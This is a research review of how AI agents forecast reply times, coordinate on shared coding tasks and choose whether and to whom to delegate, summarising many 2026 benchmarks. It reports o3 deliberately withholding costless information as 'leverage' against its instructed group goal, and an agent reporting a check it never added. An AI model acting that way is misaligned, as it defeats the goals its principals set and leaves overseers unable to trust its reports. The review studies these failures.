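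In one robustness check, the policy underestimated the person's availability by 0.2. Its average cost rose from 0.10% to 0.74% above the optimum, and its worst result rose from 1.8% to 10.3% above. On average, then, an error of this size does fairly little harm to decisions about when to ask, but it can make a time forecast badly wrong. If the true availability is 0.5 and an agent believes it is 0.3, the agent expects to wait 3.3 periods instead of 2, or 67% too long. Sensible decisions about when to ask are therefore weak evidence that an agent can forecast when a reply will come.

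The model also simplifies how people respond by treating their availability as independent from one period to the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real people tend to check in for a while, answer several questions and leave again. Under the model's assumption, an agent that has already waited ten periods expects the same remaining wait as one that has just asked, and if the periods are short, the mean wait is about 1.4 times the median. In Nachuma and Zibran's data on pull requests from three coding agents, the mean time to a decision was at least six times the median for each agent. In data like these, the expected remaining wait grows as the silence continues, so an agent should raise its forecast as it waits.

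### When the approver is an agent

An approver can also be an agent, which may shorten the wait but makes the answer uncertain in a different way. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Three of the agents review requests on financial, legal or procurement grounds. They must apply the company's policies to approve the request, reject it, or ask for documents or a prior approval, and cite the rules that support their decision.

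DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 80% of the single-stage approvals right, the best score of any model, but only 30% of the approvals with several stages, where one wrong decision fails the whole task. No model got more than 40% of the multi-stage approvals right. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each of three stages right would pass 51% of the tasks. Later stages may therefore be harder, but there were only 20 multi-stage tasks, so the gap could be partly chance. Some models found the relevant policy but did not reach a decision. One kept rereading the same documents until it ran out of context.

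The benchmark tests decisions and handoffs but doesn't include late replies, so it measures none of the three abilities involved in waiting. Its results still matter for forecasting success, because an approver that decides correctly 80% of the time will reject some valid requests. Approvers may decide correctly more often than that, because in this test they also failed if they cited the wrong rules.

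## How well agents anticipate what other agents will do

When two agents change the same program at once, each has to anticipate what the other's code will look like. If one agent renames a function and its partner expects the old name, their combined code can fail even though each wrote good code. Researchers have mostly measured whether agents succeed together, and have rarely examined what each agent expected the other to do. A team's failure doesn't necessarily mean that an agent predicted its partner wrongly, because a team can also fail when every prediction was right.

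### The same work with one agent and with two

In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of agents 652 coding tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is to add two compatible features to the same program. Each agent gets the description of one feature, its own copy of the program and a tool for messaging its partner, but it cannot see its partner's description or code. After both agents finish, the researchers merge the two agents' changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests for both features. In 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features change overlapping code.

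As a baseline, one agent did both features alone. These are the success rates:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Two-agent rate ÷ one-agent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 0.55 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 0.73 |

The two leading models solved nearly half of the tasks alone but only about a quarter in pairs. MiniMax-M2 had the largest drop, although it coded better than either Qwen model, so coding skill alone does not determine the size of the drop.

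Besides not needing to coordinate, the single agent reads both descriptions and can test the combined program, while each member of a pair has to learn about the other half from messages. The gap between their results therefore reflects missing information as well as any misjudgment of the partner.

Success fell further as teams grew. On 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three agents 46.5% and four agents 30.0%. These tasks were much easier for pairs than the benchmark as a whole. Some decline is unavoidable because each added agent has its own feature to get right. If the agents' parts succeed independently and are equally likely to succeed, the result for pairs implies a success rate of √0.686, or about 83%, for each part. At that rate, three parts would all succeed 57% of the time and four parts 47%. The actual rates were well below that, so the extra chances to fail don't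 seem to explain the whole decline.

An agent that expected a team of four to succeed as often as a team of two would be making an error much like coordination neglect in people. But Khatua and colleagues did not ask the agents for a forecast, so the decline in success with team size shows only what a forecast should have taken into account.

### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

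Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and helped them avoid conflicting changes. When an agent sent a plan in the first turn, the pair's changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named more files and line numbers. Yet pairs with the messaging tool succeeded no more often than pairs without it.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what their code should do. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed the default value of one option, made inconsistent choices, and failed the task.

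*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which neither of two agents was responsible for a convention at the boundary between their parts. An agent could finish its own part, correctly expect its partner to finish too, and still overlook such a problem.

The scoring procedure is another possible explanation. When a standard merge does not produce a program that passes the tests, the researchers keep both sides of every conflict. If that fails too, they use a small language model to try to resolve the remaining conflicts. The table shows GPT-5's success rate after each step.

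| Merging step | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Keeping both sides | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Small model resolves the rest | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Messages between agents raised GPT-5's success rate by almost half when the agents' changes were combined using only a standard merge. Automatic repairs erased the difference because they fixed many of the conflicts that messages would have prevented. Messages could therefore be quite valuable in a project without such repairs. The final scores show that messages did little to reduce the remaining failures, which can't be fixed by rearranging lines.

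### Hearing a plan and ignoring it

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. They attributed 42% to failures of expectation, in which an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as though the partner would not carry it out. Another 32% were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as an unanswered question.

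In one example of an expectation failure, an agent says it will change a file and call a function its partner is writing. The partner replies with exactly where it will insert its code. The first agent still writes its part as though the partner's code will not exist, and the merged program fails.

To use a partner's plan, an agent has to read it, predict what the merged program will look like, and write code that fits it. In the example, the agent read the plan but failed at a later step. Either it predicted the merged program wrongly, which is a forecasting error, or it predicted correctly but wrote code for the version it already had, which is an execution error.

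A second case shows how hard it is to tell these apart. One agent renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files` and changed it to accept several files. Its partner said it would continue with the version it could see. In the merged program, a list of files reached code that expected a single name, and the program crashed. The crash would have been the same whether the partner doubted that the change would make it into the final program, expected the change but forgot to allow for it, or deliberately chose the old version because it could not test its work against code missing from its workspace.

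Researchers could narrow this down by asking an agent, before the merge, what the function will be called in the final program and what it will accept. The answer would show whether the agent's forecast was wrong or the agent had trouble using a correct one. Without such a question, the label "expectation" describes how an agent behaved and only suggests what it expected.

The 42% figure also has several weaknesses:

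- The sample is small. The 95% interval runs from about 29% to 56%, and the interval for commitment from about 21% to 46%, so either could be the more common cause.
- The researchers checked the reliability of a different set of labels. Human experts agreed with an AI judge on 48 of 50 runs, but those labels described the symptoms of failure. The researchers assigned the causes by hand and give no agreement rate for them.
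- The three causes add up to 100%, although even GPT-5 working alone failed more than half of the tasks. The sample must therefore either leave out ordinary coding errors or count some of them as coordination failures.
- All 50 runs failed. Agents may ignore their partners' plans just as often in runs that succeed, where it happens to do no harm.

### Do agents distrust their partners?

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training for caution may cause expectation failures. Models learn to look for evidence and to resist claims they cannot verify, which protects them from users who try to mislead them. But an agent cannot check a partner's report that it has added a handler at line 50 of its own copy, so the agent may discount a true statement and plan as though the handler did not exist. Zhu offers a broader explanation in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, saying that models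 "are trained not to use language in a social manner".

The researchers present the caution explanation as an untested hypothesis, and one of their own cases counts against it. An agent promised to add a check to a function and later reported doing so. Its partner accepted the report and built on it, but the check was missing from the merged program.

Broken promises also make some distrust reasonable. If partners' claims hold 60% of the time, an agent that gives them a 60% chance is well calibrated. Distrust is an error only when claims hold more often than the agent expects, and measuring that requires the agent to state a probability. Making claims checkable would help whether or not the distrust is reasonable. Khatua and colleagues recommend, for example, that agents paste the exact signature of a new function (its name and inputs) into a message.

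### Results with later models

All five models in the original tests are now old. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared one agent with two agents running the same model on 47 of the tasks. The single agent solved 26, more than the two agents solved in the benchmark's standard setup.

Two agents using Relic solved 28 tasks. In Relic, agents propose rules after running into problems, and the harness enforces the rules that the team adopts. A rule might require a review of every interface change before a merge. Across the whole benchmark, Relic solved 371 of the 469 tasks (79%) that remained after Du and colleagues excluded 183 they considered broken. If no agent could solve the excluded tasks, GPT-5's original rates on the remaining tasks would be about 67% alone and 39% in pairs, and its relative loss would be the same.

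The difference between 26 and 28 solved tasks means little. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways of coordinating agents on 100 tasks and found an 18-point difference. In a second run, the difference was 3 points in the other direction.

Relic's success also doesn't show that the agents became better at predicting each other, because a harness that blocks a merge until the partner has reviewed it removes some of the need to predict. In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave new teams of GPT-5.6 Terra agents rules that earlier teams had learned. The teams' programs passed 25% of the behavioral tests without the rules, 35% when the agents could read the rules, and 41% when the harness also enforced them. The agents could read the same rules in the last two conditions, so the gain from 35% to 41% came from making them act on those rules.

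Some newer models coordinate reliably in simpler settings. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated through a shared store of notes in all 50 of their test runs. Price and size did not predict which models coordinated. OpenAI's smallest model in the test did so in 45 of 49 runs, while a larger Google model never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote notes, and less in whether they read them. An agent that writes nothing may not foresee that its partner needs the information, or it may not think of using the store.

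### One puzzle split between two agents

Coding tasks mix coordination with many other difficulties. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent can usually solve when it has all the information. It then splits the information between two copies of the same model, which exchange messages until one proposes an answer. The "tax" is the single agent's average score minus the pair's. It includes points lost in sharing information as well as points lost by misjudging a partner.

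Across 11 models, the weakest lost roughly half of their single-agent score and the strongest lost less. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid, where one misunderstanding about directions can ruin all the later steps. Sun and colleagues traced the losses to four stages of the conversation:

- **Grounding:** an agent states a "fact" that neither agent received.
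- **Querying:** neither agent asks the other for a specific missing fact.
- **Integration:** the agents settle on an answer without first combining what both of them know.
- **Re-derivation:** an agent accepts its partner's answer without working through it again.

Agents may make some of these errors, especially in querying, because they misjudge their partner. For example, an agent might not ask a question because it assumes its partner has nothing to add. But inventing a fact or skipping a calculation is poor execution, even if the agent knows exactly what its partner will do.

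Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage. Together these recovered 38% of the loss (95% interval 24% to 52%). Without the re-derivation instruction, the other three recovered only 10%. Without the integration instruction, the other three still recovered 36%, although missing integration had been the best single predictor of the loss. Fixing a behavior that often accompanies failure may therefore not help much, which is another reason to be careful with causes that researchers infer from reading failed runs.

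Agents probably do not distrust their partners in general, because in the re-derivation failures they accepted answers they could have checked. Distrust might still be a problem in CooperBench, where agents could not check each other's code.

To forecast a pair's score, an agent also needs to account for its partner's ability. On average, pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.93 out of 1 and pairs of GPT-4.1-nano agents scored 0.35. Mixed pairs scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model spoke first. A GPT-5 agent that assumed its partner was as capable as itself would overestimate a mixed pair's score by about 0.2.

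### Withholding help that costs nothing

An agent may also coordinate badly because it chooses not to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* using a game with ten agents, all running the same model. Each agent starts with some pieces of information and has tasks that each require four pieces, many of them held by other agents. A public directory shows who holds each piece. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps a copy. The researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

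To test whether agents were unwilling or unable, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software requested every missing piece, so agents only had to send what others asked for and submit finished tasks. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the number possible with perfect play.

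| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could rely on getting answers, so it understood the game, but it did poorly when it had to give them. Its private reasoning suggests that it held information back deliberately. About 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". Giving the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece nearly tripled o3's output. Explicit instructions to ask for what it needed, send what others requested and submit at once raised output by 83%.

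The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when the software made the requests. It may have handled the large number of automatic requests poorly rather than refusing to help.

The results show that an agent can predict its partners well and still coordinate badly, but they do not show that current models hoard information, because these models are also old. An agent that depends on such partners needs to forecast whether they will help. Claude Sonnet 4 agents answered 88% of requests and GPT-5-mini agents 45%. If an agent needs four pieces of information from others and each answer is independent, it gets all four on the first try about 60% of the time with Sonnet partners, but only 4% of the time with GPT-5-mini partners. An agent that assumes everyone on its team will help would be far too optimistic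 about GPT-5-mini partners.

### What a choice reveals about a forecast

An agent's choices sometimes seem to imply a prediction of what its partner will do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to name it. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can turn on a light as a signal without losing points, but the players have not agreed what the light means. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net score of 5.

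Suppose the first player thinks its partner will interpret the light correctly with probability *p* and will always guess. The expected score from using the light is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 75%. A player that uses the light therefore seems to be confident that its partner shares its convention. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 interpreted it as "dog". Each described its own choice as the usual or natural one.

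However, Gemini had also written that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that the signal was risky. It used the light anyway because 10 points was better than 5. Gemini's doubt about its partner appears only in its reasoning, so its choice is unreliable evidence of what it expected its partner to do. Hayler and colleagues likewise say that their tests do not distinguish weak reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

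Newer models give mixed results in this game. Claude Opus 5 removes the wall more often when it reasons more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. A general instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made agents remove the wall consistently.

Agents do better in some richer games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that agents achieved record coordination scores by writing programs to play the cooking game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai. They did not set a record in Hanabi, another card game. Weaker models scored lower. The scores measure how well the agents played together, not how accurately they predicted their partners.

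### Asking agents to predict their partner

The most direct evidence comes from *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), in which two agents, a robot and a simulated human, did 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. The agents could not send messages. The researchers separately switched three things on and off: whether an agent could see its partner's actions when both were in the same room, whether the two shared what they knew about where objects were, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

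Letting an agent see its partner mainly reduced wasted work, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's share of unnecessary actions falling from 44% to 33%. Sharing knowledge about objects mainly saved time, and shortened Gemini's tasks by 25%. Neither result requires better prediction, because an agent can avoid picking up a plate by seeing that its partner already has it.

The predictions were often wrong. This table shows how often the robot correctly predicted the type of action its partner would take, such as picking something up or walking somewhere. The success rates come from runs with all three options turned off.

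| Model | Tasks solved | Correct predictions, no extra information | Correct predictions, seeing and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 32% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | 76% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80% | 38% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82% | 28% | 49% |

DeepSeek solved the most tasks but made the worst predictions when it had no extra information. Llama 70B made the best predictions when it had full information but ranked third at solving tasks. Ranking these models by success rate would therefore give the wrong order for the quality of their predictions.

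Even these figures overstate how well the models anticipated their partner's next action, because a prediction counted as correct if it named what the partner was already doing. When Szlatincsán and colleagues accepted only the next action, accuracy fell by more than a third on average, and the best result in these conditions was 35%. In a separate test, the two Llama models were given the position of everything in the house, and their best result was still only 46%. Random guessing among the possible action types would be right 7% to 11% of the time, but some actions are much more common than others, so a simple rule that favors the common ones would do better.

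Having to predict the partner also made the agents less successful by 2 to 7 percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that an agent may leave a job undone because it expects its partner to do it. In most comparisons the agents wasted less effort when they made predictions, which fits this explanation. If it is right, these agents relied too much on their partner, whereas the agents with expectation failures in CooperBench didn't take their partner into account enough. But the prediction prompts were also longer and described the partner's tools, which could have affected the results.

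Asking for a prediction can therefore change the behavior that a tester wants to explain. A tester can avoid this by recording the run first, then asking a separate session that sees only what the agent had seen up to the point being tested, as Lin and colleagues did for token forecasts. Counting how often an agent mentions its partner is no substitute, because when the agents had to make predictions, they mentioned their partner in 55% to 100% of their planning steps, up from 10% to 53%, but solved fewer tasks.

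Even this study cannot show dependency neglect, because it did not ask the agents to predict their own next actions. An agent that correctly predicts its partner's next action 35% of the time might do little better at predicting its own, because its own plans also change depending on whether it finds objects. The agents also predicted only a single action, while someone assigning a job needs to know whether and when the partner will finish. An agent could be wrong about most of its partner's moves and still estimate correctly that the plates will be in the kitchen in ten minutes.

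## How agents judge what to hand over and to whom

CooperBench assigned each agent a partner and a feature, but an agent in charge of a task can often decide whether to hand part of it to another agent, and to which one. That decision depends on several forecasts, so a bad choice suggests a bad forecast but does not show which one.

### What a handoff costs

Handing work over pays if

expected gain − (briefing + waiting + checking + repair) > 0.

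The gain from handing over work is what the agent saves by not doing it, plus the value of any improvement in the result. The repair term is the chance that the result is wrong multiplied by the time and resources needed to fix it.

Suppose an agent fixing a bug needs a database query. It could write the query in 12 minutes, with a 20% chance of a mistake. A specialist subagent would take 6 minutes, with a 10% chance. But the agent would first have to explain the database to the specialist, and would then need longer to check the query than if it had written it itself. If the specialist's query is wrong, the agent must also work out what the code was meant to do before fixing it. Assume that checking finds every mistake.

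| Minutes | Agent does it | Specialist does it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 0 | 4 |
| Writing the query, or waiting for it | 12 | 6 |
| Checking | 2 | 6 |
| Expected repair | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

The specialist is twice as fast and makes half as many mistakes, but using it takes four minutes longer. An agent that looks only at speed and error rates will choose wrongly. If the agent has six minutes of other work to do while it waits, it loses no time by waiting, and using the specialist saves two minutes.

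Some harnesses give their agents rules of thumb instead of having them make this calculation. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces one such set. The agent should keep a job if its very next step depends on the result or the job is tightly coupled to other work. It should delegate concrete, self-contained jobs that can run in parallel with its own. Such rules limit waiting and briefing without the agent having to forecast either.

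### Whether to delegate

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested how well agents decide whether to delegate, using 166 workplace tasks such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation about them. They wrote an ideal delegation plan for each task and judged that one agent could do 77 of the tasks efficiently alone, while the other 89 called for subagents. The under-delegation rate is the share of those 89 tasks on which the agent used no subagent. The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it used at least one. Both rates ignore subagents that only help with planning.

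The last column of the table below is the percentage of tasks the agent delegated when the plan called for delegation, minus the percentage it delegated when the plan did not. An agent that ignored the difference between the two kinds of task would score about zero.

| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 26 |
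| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 26 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 33 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 11 |

Sol has the lowest under-delegation rate only because it delegated almost everything. The models differ widely in how willing they are to delegate, but six of the eight are about equally good at distinguishing the two kinds of task.

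An agent's willingness to delegate also depends on the harness. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had general-purpose subagents instead of specialized ones, its under-delegation rate rose to 52.8% and its over-delegation rate fell to 9.0%. It delegated less but more selectively, with a difference of 38 points between how often it delegated when it should have and when it shouldn't have. Even in the same harness, models from one company can differ widely in how often they use subagents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) let agents choose how to review a set of files in Claude Code. Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Fable 5 in 44, while Opus 5 seems not to use them unless someone asks.

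The rates in *MS-Eval* are only as reliable as the plans they are based on. Ding and colleagues wrote the plans to allow as much parallel work as possible and to keep bulky research out of the main agent's context, but did not weigh these benefits against the financial cost. When they gave DeepSeek the ideal plans, it followed them almost perfectly and succeeded about as often as a single agent. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer steps, by their measure of speed, but cost about 3.2 times as much. Someone who cares more about money than time could reasonably prefer an agent that "under-delegates".

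### Whom to choose

An agent that has decided to delegate may still pick the wrong helper. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models from seven companies call on one another during web research, customer service and function-calling tasks. The helper saw its instructions but none of the earlier conversation. The researchers varied what the agent knew about its possible helpers and checked how often it picked the one with the best record on the relevant skill.

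| What the agent knew | Delegations scored | Best helper chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Published claims, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two AI judges, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, available only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

In the three conditions with information in the prompt, the agent could also look up that information during the task. Choosing at random among the ten helpers would find the best one 10% of the time.

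The best result, 29.5%, is less of an improvement than it appears. The agents made 36 good choices out of 122, compared with 48 out of 339 when they had only names. The rate rose because they made far fewer other choices, even though they picked the best helper fewer times. Gao, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between 20.8% and 29.5% to how the agents received the information, but with this many delegations it could also be chance.

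Choosing a second-best helper is not always an error, because the rankings came from small samples. One model's rating for following company policy was based on 11 tasks. Some agents did show a bias that skill does not obviously explain. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as random choice would, though over only 52 delegations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance.

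Better choices did not raise average success. On the web research tasks, agents scored 40.7% when given only names and 40.8% when they could request success rates. One reason is that they rarely delegated, averaging at most 0.41 times per task. Gao, Wang and colleagues estimate that ideal delegation would raise scores by 15 to 31 points, but the estimate assumes that the best helper takes over the whole task and that nothing is lost in the handoff. Much of that gain would come from weak agents passing their work to strong ones.

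A single success rate can also mislead when a helper is good at one kind of task and bad at another. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) gives an example from code generation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on easy problems (91% and 90%), but GPT-4o solved only 38% of hard ones, while Claude solved 57%.

Qiao's method keeps a separate record for each helper, skill and kind of task. Kinds of task differ in difficulty, in whether the steps depend on one another, and in whether they need tools. Each record has two numbers, *α* for successes and *β* for failures. They start from the helper's own stated confidence, which counts as a small number of past tasks. The estimated chance of success is

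*μ* = *α* / (*α* + *β*),

and the variance, which shows how uncertain the estimate is, is

*u* = *αβ* / [(*α* + *β*)²(*α* + *β* + 1)].

The helper's score is *μ* − 0.5√*u*. The agent delegates only if the best helper's score beats its own by more than 0.05.

Suppose two helpers both start with *α* = *β* = 1. One then succeeds at 2 of 2 tasks and the other at 15 of 20. Their estimated chances of success are 75% and 73%, but their scores are 0.65 and 0.68, so the helper with the longer record ranks higher. If the agent's own score is 0.65, it should do the work itself, because the higher-ranked helper's lead of 0.03 is too small to justify delegating.

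On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software fixes, the method solved 31.4% of the tasks, compared with 22.3% when each agent had one success rate per skill. Keeping separate records without the penalty for uncertainty gave 26.5%, so both parts of the method helped. Almost all the improvement came from fixes with dependent steps, where success rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. With only one rate per skill, the system kept giving these fixes to an agent whose good record came from simple edits.

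On GAIA, the web research benchmark, the score rose from 38.1% to 44.2%. But Qiao's GAIA figures are inconsistent, because the stated number of tasks at each difficulty level would require a success rate above 100% at the middle level. The counts for the middle and hardest levels are probably swapped, in which case the reported gain on the hardest tasks is based on 25 tasks instead of 86. The models are also old. Using 12 kinds of task instead of three reduced the GAIA score to 39.5% because each record held too little evidence.

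Knowledge of helpers also mattered in *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gave a main agent three kinds of notes from earlier runs. Removing the notes on how well each model performs lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for practical tips and 1.2 for notes on workflow. The differences are modest and come from only four tasks.

### What goes missing between agents

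*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) removed the problem of choosing a helper by using the same model for the main agent and its subagents. The questions were easy to divide because each asked for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, the main agent could not search but could send questions to subagents that could. The main agent was told to delegate every item in one of these, and could answer from memory instead in the other.

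The table shows average accuracy across four models and four sets of questions. Facts from after the cutoff are too recent to be in the models' training data.

| | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| May delegate | 74% | 64% |

Required delegation did worse than a single agent in 21 of 32 comparisons, better in 10 and the same in one. Optional delegation did worse in 22, better in seven and the same in three. The largest losses were on GPT-5's answers about recent economic growth, where accuracy fell from 89% to 35% with required delegation.

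Some errors came from the instructions agents gave their subagents. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but the user had asked about the book. When GPT-5 delegated questions about recent books and specified what kind of work the title referred to, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. A single agent can make the same mistake in a search query, but it sees the results and still has the original question.

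Information was also lost when subagents reported back, because the main agent received only their final answers. It might not learn that a website had blocked the search, and could send another subagent to the same site. On questions where a page refused access, single agents were right 73% of the time, compared with 54% when delegation was required and 52% when it was optional.

Requiring subagents to mention pages they could not open did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy on the recent growth questions rose from 35% to 44% with required delegation, but the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, each about four countries, so chance may explain part of both changes.

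### The 2025 taxonomy and later work

Earlier research mostly classified failures instead of measuring their causes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known scheme. The team studied 150 runs closely, identified 14 kinds of failure, and labeled more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent systems. System design problems made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of the result 23.5%. The annotators agreed well on the labels, but the systems and models are now old.

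Later researchers looked more closely at the messages. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme that classifies individual handoffs rather than whole runs and has four types of failure: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. GPT-5's confusion of a book with a song looks like referential drift. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact. Like the analysis of failed runs in CooperBench, it leaves out runs that succeeded.

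These schemes have less evidence behind them than their number suggests. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found only two that focused mainly on coordination between agents. The review lists coordination failures as one of six groups of problems. Other groups include errors in tool use, planning and long tasks, which a single agent can also make.

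The more important change is the comparison with a single agent, because a count of failures in teams cannot show which of them delegation caused. For example, Stojanovska and colleagues found that 11% of repeat searches under delegation were essentially the same search again, compared with 7% for single agents. Most of the repetition would therefore probably have happened without delegation.

### Misjudging the helper, oneself or the handoff

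The clearest evidence is for losses at the handoff. Stojanovska and colleagues required the main agent to delegate to a helper that was the same model, so the nine-point loss on recent facts cannot come from delegating too little or picking a weaker helper. Distrust explains little of the loss, because main agents challenged fewer than 1% of the helper's correct answers. They often asked for a correct answer again, which wasted effort but left the right answer available.

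Agents' misjudgments of themselves had a smaller effect in that study. Agents that could choose whether to delegate answered 21% of items from memory and scored two to three points lower than agents that had to delegate. In one case, gpt-oss-120b misremembered a book's year but found the right one when it had to delegate.

The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found should also make agents delegate too little, since they overrate their own work. Yet in *MS-Eval*, five of the eight models had a higher rate of over-delegation than of under-delegation. These models may have been even more optimistic about the subagents than about themselves, or have ignored the cost of using them. The harness also showed them examples of delegation, which may have encouraged it.

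Models may be no better at judging themselves than at judging others. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models to predict whether their own and each other's answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Neither had an advantage with its own answers. If the same were true of agents, a poor forecast of a helper's success would be part of a general weakness in forecasting success rather than dependency neglect.

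The evidence that agents misjudge helpers is mixed. Agents in *DecisionBench* chose poorly when they knew only the helpers' names, but that was because they lacked information. When the prompt included measured success rates, they still chose the best helper only about a fifth of the time, which looks more like neglect of the information they had. However, the success rates were noisy, and an agent may have had a good reason to prefer a cheaper helper.

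Agents in these experiments were never asked to forecast how much work briefing, checking or repair would take, so the results cannot show whether agents fail to account for that work.

### Where delegation pays

Delegation helps most when parts of a task can run at the same time or would fill up the main agent's context. Ding and colleagues paired each run that had subagents available with a single-agent run on the same task. In 41 pairs, parallel work turned a failure into a success, and in another 88 it made a success cheaper or faster. Keeping bulky material in the subagents' contexts did the same in 148 pairs. But unnecessary delegation made 124 successful runs more expensive, and errors passed on by subagents caused more than half of the cases where a success became a failure.

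Some of the gains in these pairs did not come from delegation, because the main agent never used a subagent in 305 of the 625 pairs that favored the setup with subagents. It also never used one in 254 of the unfavorable pairs. Of the remaining pairs, 320 favored delegation and 449 did not.

Kimi K3 gained the most from having subagents available, though it delegated on only about a third of the tasks. Its success rate rose by 10.2 points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. Qwen3.8-Max's success rate rose as much, but it cost $1.00 more per task. Sol's success rate fell and its cost rose by $4.20 per task.

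A weak agent may also benefit from dividing up its work. In *Lost in Delegation*, requiring the small model Qwen3-30B to delegate improved its results in six of eight comparisons, by up to 25 points. In *SwarmBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24% alone and 33% when it directed subagents, which could run on other inexpensive models. The highest-scoring main agent, GPT-5.4, averaged 50%, but Gao, Jin and colleagues did not test it alone, so its score does not show how much the subagents helped.

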